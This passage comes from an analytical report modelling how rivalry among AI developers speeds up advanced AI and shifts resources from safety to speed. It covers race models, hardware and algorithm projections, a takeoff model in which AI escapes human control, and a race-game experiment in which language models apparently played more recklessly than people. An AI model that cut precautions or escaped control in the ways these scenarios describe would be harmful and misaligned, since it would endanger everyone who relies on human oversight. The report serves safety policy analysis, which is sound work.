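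That calculation assumes that researchers would find better algorithms just as fast with much less hardware for experiments. The table shows the results if having less hardware would slow them down.

| | Hardware, growth a year | Algorithms, growth a year | Wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rivalry | 4× | 3× | 2.8 years | None |
| Without it, algorithms unaffected | 2× | 3× | 3.9 years | 1.1 years |
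| Without it, algorithms half dependent on hardware | 2× | 2.3× | 4.6 years | 1.8 years |
| Without it, algorithms fully dependent on hardware | 2× | 1.7× | 5.6 years | 2.8 years |

In the bottom row, algorithms and hardware both improve at half their usual growth rate, so everything takes twice as long. The delay depends more on whether algorithmic progress slows too than on its exact rate. With Ho and colleagues' sixfold improvement instead of threefold, the delay would range from 0.6 years if algorithms are unaffected to 2.2 years if they are fully dependent.

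The delay also depends on how far away the goal is. A goal that requires 1,000,000 times today's effective compute is twice as far away on this scale, so every delay in the table doubles. An estimate of acceleration has to be for a specific capability, because the same rivalry may bring one milestone forward by months and a harder one by years.

The example also assumes that rivalry changes how fast hardware grows. Rivalry may instead have raised spending once, with growth continuing at the same pace from a higher level. If that one-time increase doubled the stock of hardware, removing rivalry would set the industry back by a factor of two, which would take ln 2 / ln 12 years, or 3.3 months, to make up. If algorithms depend fully on hardware, the setback would eventually reach six months. If rivalry doubled spending, it could therefore have brought AI forward by a few months or by almost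 three years, and an assessor needs several years of spending data to tell which is closer.

### How much algorithms depend on hardware

Whitfill and colleagues take the position of the table's bottom row and try to test it. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled every seven months. They assume that it depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve at a rate given by

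dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and E is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means that experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, so in the long run algorithms grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental computing power. In the worked example λ/β would be ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79.

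If computing power for training and experiments grows half as fast as before, algorithms therefore eventually improve half as fast too, and the time horizon grows half as fast. The adjustment takes months rather than years because computing power is growing so quickly. The result changes if researchers' labour also contributes to better algorithms, as in the table's third row, unless a slowdown in computing power also slows hiring.

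The test used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family had the same algorithms but different amounts of training. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose roughly linearly with computing power, and one shared slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation within families and benchmarks. This supports the link from training to capability, but it doesn't test whether algorithms need hardware, because the comparison held algorithms constant.

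Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80 percent reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the progress has to happen in the slow period. This shows how an assessor can turn a path of spending into a date, but the delays come from a slowdown that OpenAI itself projected, so they don't estimate the effect of rivalry.

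Progress since 2024 is hard to reconcile with strict dependence, because it sped up while developers' computing costs grew no faster than before. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. According to *METR Time Horizons*, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend, equivalent to two extra years of progress.

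The clearest evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this, and that METR attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

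Newer data might show a sharper acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for its models' error in predicting text from the company's own code. The error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to early 2026. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning and covers only one company's code, so capability isn't necessarily growing seven times faster. But a forecast that extends the 2022 to 2025 trend probably puts the baseline date too late.

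These findings are evidence against the bottom row as a description of the last two years. But all of this progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, so they don't show that a large cut in hardware would leave algorithmic progress unaffected. AI assistants also run on chips, so the more research they do, the more research labour depends on computing power, which brings the third row closer to the bottom one. For a large, lasting slowdown, the range between the two middle estimates, 1.1 and 1.8 years, seems too narrow, and an assessor would do better to keep using all three delays.

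A faster baseline shortens all of these delays. If the overall pace doubled, effective compute would grow 144-fold a year and the goal would be 1.4 years away. Halving that pace would add 1.4 years instead of 2.8.

### What chip limits on Moonshot can show

A cut in computing power imposed from outside would be better evidence than any of these trends, and American export rules may be causing one. In November 2026 a new rule began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such chips.

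A doubled release interval would resemble the bottom row of the table, but so far the doubling is only expected and has not been observed. American companies are also making distillation harder, so if Moonshot does slow down, it will be unclear which restriction caused it. Release intervals are also an imperfect measure of progress, since a company may release models less often but improve each one by more.

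Longer intervals between releases increase the average lag behind the frontier, even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose every model is three months behind when it comes out. If releases are six months apart, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. If they are twelve months apart, it averages nine. Moonshot is also a follower, so its experience may be better evidence of how much a company with few chips can do by copying than of how quickly the leaders would advance with fewer chips.

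### Spending that rivalry did not cause

The worked example assumed that hardware growth would halve without rivalry. No published estimate settles the real figure, and the easiest mistake is to attribute all AI spending to the race, when much of it has other causes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, most of which the frontier developers don't use. Second Thoughts notes that some companies are racing to beat competitors and others just to make money quickly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that higher revenue pays for more computing power. A company without rivals would also have that reason to expand.

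A better estimate takes what the frontier developers spend and subtracts what their expected sales would justify if no rival were close. For example, if they spend $120 billion a year and sales would justify $70 billion, rivalry accounts for the other $50 billion. The calculation requires a judgement about prices, because a company without rivals could charge more and might sell less. An estimate that AI progress would almost stop without competition probably leaves out the spending that sales would justify anyway.

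Estimates can also go wrong by ignoring duplicated work. If three companies each train a model with 10^27 operations, the industry has used 3 × 10^27, but its best model benefits from only 10^27, plus whatever the companies have learned from one another. Treating the total as one large training run overstates effective compute threefold, which equals 5.3 months of growth if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Some of the duplication is useful, because three teams trying different methods are more likely to find one that works. An estimate contains this error if it gives the same date whether one company spends the industry's total budget or ten companies split it.

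Some macroeconomic models fix the timing of AI's arrival in advance, so they cannot show whether competition brings it sooner. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households expect that those who are richer when transformative AI arrives will control more of its labour. They all save more to increase their share, so nobody gets ahead. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. However much households save, the probability that the technology arrives in a given year stays the same. Maresca acknowledges that private research spending probably affects the pace, but leaves this out to keep the model manageable, which is sensible for studying interest rates.

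## Modelling how rivalry moves resources from safety to speed

A developer can use money and chips to reach a capability sooner or to make the system less likely to cause a disaster. Rivalry affects both the size of the budget and how the developer divides it. If a company that spends six months on testing would lose to one that skips it, each company has a reason to test less.

### Winning by taking fewer precautions

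A lot of later work builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

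A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much a team can gain by being careless. If μ is 10, dropping all precautions adds at most 1 point to a score that depends mostly on capability. If μ is 0.5, dropping them can lift the weakest team above the strongest.

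Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to the team, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain, εse/μ, equals the cost, ε/n, when

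s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety.

With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, a team that starts from complete safety and cuts it by one percentage point gains 0.01 from better odds of winning and loses 0.002 from the added risk of disaster. Every team therefore makes the cut, and they all keep cutting until the gain and loss are equal, which happens at 20 percent safety and an 80 percent chance of disaster. Each team still wins one time in five, so none has gained an advantage.

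This model does not measure time explicitly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) treats capability as the speed at which a firm could develop AI without precautions, so precautions slow development. Under that interpretation, careless teams also finish earlier, but the scores cannot be converted into years.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. In the first case, more capable teams take more precautions. When teams know everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with a lead of Δ, the runner-up must accept a safety level Δ below the leader's. This is worthwhile only if the leader's safety is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e.

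The table applies their formulas to μ = 1 and shows the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60.0% | 72.2% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity usually raise the danger. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. But adding teams can lower the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak.

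The race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capability, because that knowledge gives some teams a reason to take more risks. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by skipping precautions, and a leader that knows its rival is close can take few precautions without losing its lead. This seems to count against proposals that AI companies should publish measurements of their capability, but the result depends on how likely a small lead is to win the race.

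In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a draft of work published in 2024, Emery, Park and Trager let a team with a slightly lower score win by luck. They find that, with two teams, public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead is very likely to decide the winner. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a team's chances less, and most teams that can see the gap between them take more precautions. Only closely matched teams still race hard. The assessor therefore needs to ask whether a month's lead would decide who gets most of the reward or only slightly improve the odds.

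Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. They instead model overall safety as a weighted sum of what the winner and the loser do. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight increases, because losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners, and because each team is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. Counting only the leading laboratory's safety work may therefore miss much of the danger.

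### When safety helps a developer win

In a LessWrong discussion of the model, *AI arms race*, a commenter objected that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be effective in the real world. Customers may also leave a company whose product deletes their files. If so, a developer that cuts precautions gains less of an advantage than it hoped.

The model can easily include safety work that also improves the product. Suppose a team regains, through a better product, half of the score it loses to safety. The equilibrium safety level then doubles. For five teams that do not know their capabilities, with μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 60 percent. If teams regain four-fifths of the loss, they choose complete safety and rivalry adds no danger.

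The objection is therefore strong for faults that customers notice before or soon after they buy. It is weaker for a system that works well for years and then causes a disaster, because its sales don't show the risk beforehand. The disaster also harms the rival's customers, so a buyer gains little protection by choosing the more careful company. An assessor can estimate the recovered share separately for each kind of precaution, and should not assume that a company with a reliable product has also prepared for rare disasters.

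Safety and research can also help each other without any effect on customers. Emery and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and co-authors in which the two are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. A company that cannot control its best system may have to keep it off the market, so better control raises the return on capability. But safety and research can still compete for the same staff and money in the short term.

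It is also hard to separate safety work from commercial work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it easier to control and easier to sell. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories and assumes that half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. On that assumption, a company's safety budget would leave out half of what it learns about safety. Counting all work labelled "safety" would instead overstate what the company spends on safety, because the company would have done some of that work anyway to make its product usable. One useful check is to ask which tasks a company would drop if it had to release a month earlier, since rivalry threatens those tasks.

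### Dividing a limited budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a May 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models both the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the risk of catastrophe. Firms compete to build AGI, which can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival.

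If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed rather than safety. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Total spending hasn't changed, so an estimate based on it would miss both effects.

The paper also identifies a critical market size, above which each firm expects to lose rather than gain from the arrival of AGI but races anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, and uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms race despite expecting to lose.

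Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer below the critical size and more dangerous above it.

### An example with a date and a danger

A much simpler model than the paper's, with invented numbers, reproduces these results. In it, n firms split a fixed pool of resources equally, and each firm puts a fraction y of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. If all firms choose the same y, AGI has a hazard rate of 0.4y a year, so the expected wait is 1/(0.4y) years. The winner's AGI causes a disaster with probability equal to the winner's y. The winner gets V = $100 billion if its AGI is safe, a disaster costs every firm L = $100 billion, and the discount rate r is 5 percent.

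When AGI arrives, each firm has a 1/n chance of being the winner, and all of them share the danger. The arrival is therefore worth (1 − y)V/n − yL to each firm. In today's money, the race is worth

Π = [0.4y/(0.4y + r)] × [(1 − y)V/n − yL]

A firm that moves a little more into speed is more likely to win now, but its AGI becomes more dangerous, and finishing now means giving up Π, the value of continuing the race. These effects balance when

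y = (V − Π)/(2(V + L))

With the numbers above, in billions of dollars, this is (100 − Π)/400. A firm puts less than 25 percent of its resources into speed if it expects to gain from the race, and more if it expects to lose. The table shows the equilibrium for the original pool and for one in which every firm has twice the resources.

| Firms | Expected arrival | Chance of disaster | Value of arrival to each firm | Expected arrival, doubled resources | Chance of disaster, doubled resources |
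|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 years | 15.5% | $69.1bn | 10.0 years | 12.5% |
| 2 | 11.2 years | 22.4% | $16.5bn | 5.8 years | 21.6% |
| 3 | 10.0 years | 25.0% | $0 | 5.0 years | 25.0% |
| 4 | 9.5 years | 26.3% | −$7.9bn | 4.7 years | 26.7% |
| 6 | 9.0 years | 27.7% | −$15.6bn | 4.4 years | 28.4% |

The critical market size is three. With six firms in the race, each expects to lose $10.8 billion in today's money, and all of them would be better off if nobody ever built AGI. But if one firm stops while the other five continue as before, its expected loss grows to $18.0 billion, because it gives up its chance of the prize but is still exposed to the disaster.

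Doubling the resources ends the race sooner, so each firm discounts its expected gain or loss less. With two firms, the expected gain Π rises from $10.6 billion to $13.7 billion, and each firm takes more care to protect it. With six, the expected loss grows from $10.8 billion to $13.5 billion, and each firm takes slightly more risk to win.

In an industry with two firms, doubling both firms' resources brings AGI forward by 5.4 years and lowers the chance of disaster by 0.8 percentage points. Splitting the original resources among six firms brings AGI forward by only about two years but raises the chance of disaster by 5.3 points. Treating earlier arrival as a sign of greater danger would therefore rank the two changes in the wrong order.

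The example also shows why companies might ask for rules that bind them. If all six firms could commit to the share that is best for them jointly, they would put 5.8 percent into speed. The chance of disaster would fall to 5.8 percent, and the race would be worth $3.1 billion to each firm instead of −$10.8 billion. The wait would be 43 years, which the firms accept because the example counts only their own profits and losses. Patients waiting for new medicines might prefer a different rule. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules partly out of self-interest, since common limits relieve them of the pressure to keep pace.

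A firm can also try to slow its rivals by committing first. In the two-firm case, if one firm commits to a speed share of 20 percent instead of 22.4, the other cuts its share to 21.9 percent. Both gain, although the first gains only about $0.2 billion. If the first firm instead commits to 10 percent, its rival goes down only to 20 percent. The chance of disaster falls to 16.7 percent, but the race is then worth $7.3 billion to the careful firm and $20 billion to its rival. In this example, a firm acting alone can therefore hold back a little without ending up worse off, but much less than would be good for both.

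Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, rules on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help under some conditions. Limiting computing power delays AGI in every case but makes it more dangerous if there are few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

In at least one model, having more firms does not always mean more danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a disaster that strikes if an unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but further competitors make the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. For a danger of this kind, finding out how much risk the most reckless firm would accept is more useful than counting firms.

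The worked example also assumes that danger depends on the share of resources devoted to safety. If it depends on the amount, a growing industry could become safer while its safety share falls. For example, a company that goes from spending 5 percent of $10 billion on safety to 3 percent of $100 billion spends six times as much on it. The share is the better measure if larger systems need proportionally more testing, while the amount is better if safety research produces methods that work on any system. Critics of the race tend to cite the share and companies tend to cite the amount, so an assessor should decide which one matters before looking at either.

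### An experiment with small prizes

Models can show what firms would do if they calculated correctly, but people may behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people recruited online played a simple race game. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

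Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe also earned more points in each round, whatever the other player did.

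At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect slightly more, 61 points each, in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, but only 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group.

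| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

People played about as safely at 60 percent as at 90. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that people would play more safely at 90 percent. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task also did not predict their choices.

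The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added this group later, and about 69 percent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. The differences between groups are no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

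The clearest pattern is that players responded to each other. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, although the researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter with each additional step of lead, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. After a player chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent, that player was more likely to choose Unsafe again if their lead was larger. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

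The experiment's main limitation for judging real companies is that every participant had a rival. Without a group that developed the technology alone, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Some may have come from the extra points that Unsafe earned in every round. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the models concern disasters that harm everyone. A better test would compare people with and without a rival, reward both choices equally until the end, and let one player's Unsafe choices wipe out both players' earnings.

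The participants were also playing for only a few pounds, with no colleagues, regulators or customers to answer to. *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) reported that leading language models playing the same race used more extreme and less varied strategies than people did. As companies leave more development decisions to AI agents, the agents' behaviour may become as relevant as the human participants'.

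## Working through a race that reports both the date and the danger

In the worked example with one to six firms, the danger depended only on how each firm divided its resources, so waiting longer did not by itself make AI safer. Gan's model of competing companies adds safety knowledge that builds up month by month. It gives both the time until very advanced AI arrives and the probability of a catastrophe on the way.

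### The parts of the model

The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can fully automate the software engineering behind AI research and ends when AI surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is a loss of human control over AI. The model includes this risk only during takeoff, on the assumption that an AI still under control at the end could help keep its successors safe.

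Each company has its own computing power, which doubles every six months whatever the company does. The company divides it among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period and grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where K is computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of that research when AI of capability F helps with it. This productivity rises tenfold over the period because better AI speeds up work on its successors. The square root means that four times the computing power only doubles the pace. At full speed the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the second half of the progress takes only about three of them.

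A company that cuts its research share loses less time than the cut suggests, because its computing power keeps growing. With Gan's numbers, the length of the takeoff period in months, T, follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore adds only about four months.

Safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 a month if the company spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety. This knowledge reduces the hazard rate, which is

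[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state risk of having AI of capability F in use for a month, and k(F) is the transition risk of each unit of capability gained. At full speed, each accounts for half of the danger. Because of the last term, the danger at a given capability and pace halves about every eight months. A slower company spends more months exposed to state risk, but it reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge.

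The last part is the contest for commercial leadership. Suppose each company will have a business worth $100 billion at the end of the takeoff period, and one of them will also win a $300 billion prize. The dollar amounts are illustrative, and only their three-to-one ratio comes from the model. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against each rival by 1.078, so a company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. A catastrophe at any company destroys every company's business and the prize.

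### What a month of delay is worth

The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. At full speed V is 0.083, or 8.3 percent, so an extra month lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 1.303 and the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. In the baseline, V falls as development slows. Companies keep slowing down until V is so low that they would lose as much from another month of delay as they would gain.

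Under a common rule, all the companies arrive a month later together, so nobody's odds of winning the prize change. The only cost is a later profit, which the discount rate r puts at 0.25 percent a month. The companies jointly count all the danger, so they stop slowing down when

V = r = 0.25 percent

Now suppose that each company chooses its own speed, but a lottery decides who wins the prize. With three companies, each creates a third of the danger. A company that delays alone lowers the total cumulative hazard by only V/3 but still pays the full cost of waiting. It stops when V/3 = r, or for N companies when

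V = Nr = 0.75 percent

In a real contest, the company that delays also loses ground to its rivals. A month's delay lowers its chance of the prize from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which costs it $5 billion. Since it expects $200 billion in all, that is a loss of 2.5 percent. With the cost of waiting, the month costs 2.75 percent, and V has to be three times as large to make up for it:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 8.3 percent

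Here κ, the sensitivity of the odds to a month's head start, is 0.075, and π, the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, is one half.

### The date and the danger side by side

In the results table, three companies race in every row except the last two, where a common rule sets their research share. The formula for T gives the 37 months in the second row.

| | V at which companies stop slowing | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
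|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each company counts all the danger it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | Not reached | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Compared with the common rule, the race brings very advanced AI forward by 51 months and adds 69 percentage points of risk. The companies spend the same share on safety in every row, so all the added risk comes from speed.

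Even a research share of 0.06 percent is more computing power than the company owned at the start, because its total has grown about 2,900-fold by month 69. The model therefore removes the rivalry but keeps the spending on chips. If companies bought fewer chips once they stopped racing, the same research share would take longer to produce the technology.

The 12-month cap represents foreign competition. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. With the cap, the common rule removes 28 points of risk instead of 69.

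Companies could reduce the danger much more with the same year if they spent it differently. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a company that devotes a year entirely to safety research and then follows the full-speed path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it, and the rest goes to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in the baseline. Customers would get no service for the first two years, which few companies could afford.

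Moving resources to safety can also lower the danger without any delay, which in this report's terms is a change in outcome with no change in acceleration. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), a single company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period. Every level of capability still arrives on its original date, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period.

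### Separating the contest from the hazard externality

The race is faster than the common rule because each company wants to take the prize from its rivals and each counts only a third of the danger it creates. How much of the extra speed we attribute to the contest for the prize depends on which of these two causes we remove first.

| | Removing the contest first | Removing the externality first |
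|---|---|---|
| Risk in the race | 75% | 75% |
| Risk after removing one cause | 12% | 33% |
| Risk after removing both | 6% | 6% |
| Contest's share of the reduction | 91% | 39% |

The two shares average 65 percent. They differ so much because the effects of the two causes multiply. A company's private loss from delay is 2.75 percent a month, and counting only a third of the danger triples the V it needs to accept that loss. Removing either cause therefore undoes most of the effect of the other.

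The relevant figure is 91 percent for a policy that only makes the prize less dependent on speed. It would be 39 percent if the law already made each company bear the full cost of the danger it creates. Quoting 91 percent as the contest's share of the danger without stating the order of these two changes leaves out a choice that more than doubles the figure.

The order matters less for the date. Removing the contest first accounts for 37 of the 51 months, and removing it second for 32.

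Gan also refits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent and, by the formula for T, lengthens the takeoff period to about 48 months. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second, averaging 44 percent. The hazard externality is the larger cause on average, because companies need a smaller prize to make them hurry when there is less danger to avoid.

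Below about 11.8 percent, the model can no longer reproduce the assumed race. At 10 percent, a month of delay at full speed is worth 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent at which companies stop slowing without any contest. They would put more than half of their computing power into research even if a lottery awarded the prize. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent for extremely bad outcomes, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

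### More companies and shared findings

With two companies instead of three, the takeoff period lasts 27.7 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five, it lasts 14.6 months and the chance is 81 percent. When there are more rivals, each company takes a smaller share of the danger into account and has more competitors to take the prize from. Each newcomer here brings its own computing power, unlike in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

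These figures are based on the assumption that adding a company leaves the industry's total danger unchanged as long as everyone keeps the same research share. If each new company adds its own danger, companies may respond by doing less research. In Gan's calculations, the total risk still rises with each added company, from one to five.

In the model, companies would also slow to the pace set by a common rule, without anyone forcing them to, if they all published their capability findings at once. They would then work from one shared frontier, so a company that did more research would move its rivals forward as much as itself, and its odds of winning the prize would stay the same. Its extra work would also shift the danger and the arrival date in the same proportion, so it would compare all of V with r, just as it would under a common rule.

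In practice, companies publish after a delay, which gives them a head start, and they can keep some research private. Foreign rivals can also read what American companies publish, so the AI Futures Project would limit compulsory publication within the United States mainly to safety research, at least until there is an international agreement. The result supports the claim that secrecy gives companies a reason to race more strongly than the claim that today's open-weight releases slow anyone down.

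### One company's restraint

If one company slows down, its two rivals respond only partly. The table compares this with a rule that sets the same research share for all three companies. The dates follow from the formula for T.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' share | First arrival | Chance of catastrophe | Arrival if all do the same | Chance of catastrophe if all do the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
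| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 months | 57% | 69 months | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 33.1 months | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 28.2 months | 52% |

Restraint by one company achieves 27 to 30 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would. Even at its most extreme, this restraint delays the first arrival by only about two months.

Most of the 18-point fall in risk, which comes with only two months of delay, results from an assumption. The model assigns a third of the danger to each company, so when one almost stops, nearly a third of the cumulative hazard disappears. That alone lowers the risk from 75 to 61 percent. The remaining four points come from the rivals slowing down. If the danger depends mainly on the first company to build the technology, one company's restraint would lower the risk much less than it does in the table.

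The rivals might even speed up. A small act of restraint by one company makes the others go faster if the ratio of the prize to each company's secure business is below N(N − 2), where N is the number of companies. With three companies the threshold is three, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a small restraint produces almost no response. With five companies the threshold would be fifteen.

In this model, rivals react only to their chances of winning the prize. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes another influence on them. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. This could spread precautions that barely slow development. It is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress, and Amodei himself proposes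 legislation that would include speed limits and pacing.

A private agreement among the companies would also face legal problems. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions from American antitrust law give only partial protection. A common rule would probably therefore need the government's help.

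### What the White House accord changes

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord concerns AI in general, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology.

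Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on the same day he promised that the government would not limit AI development.

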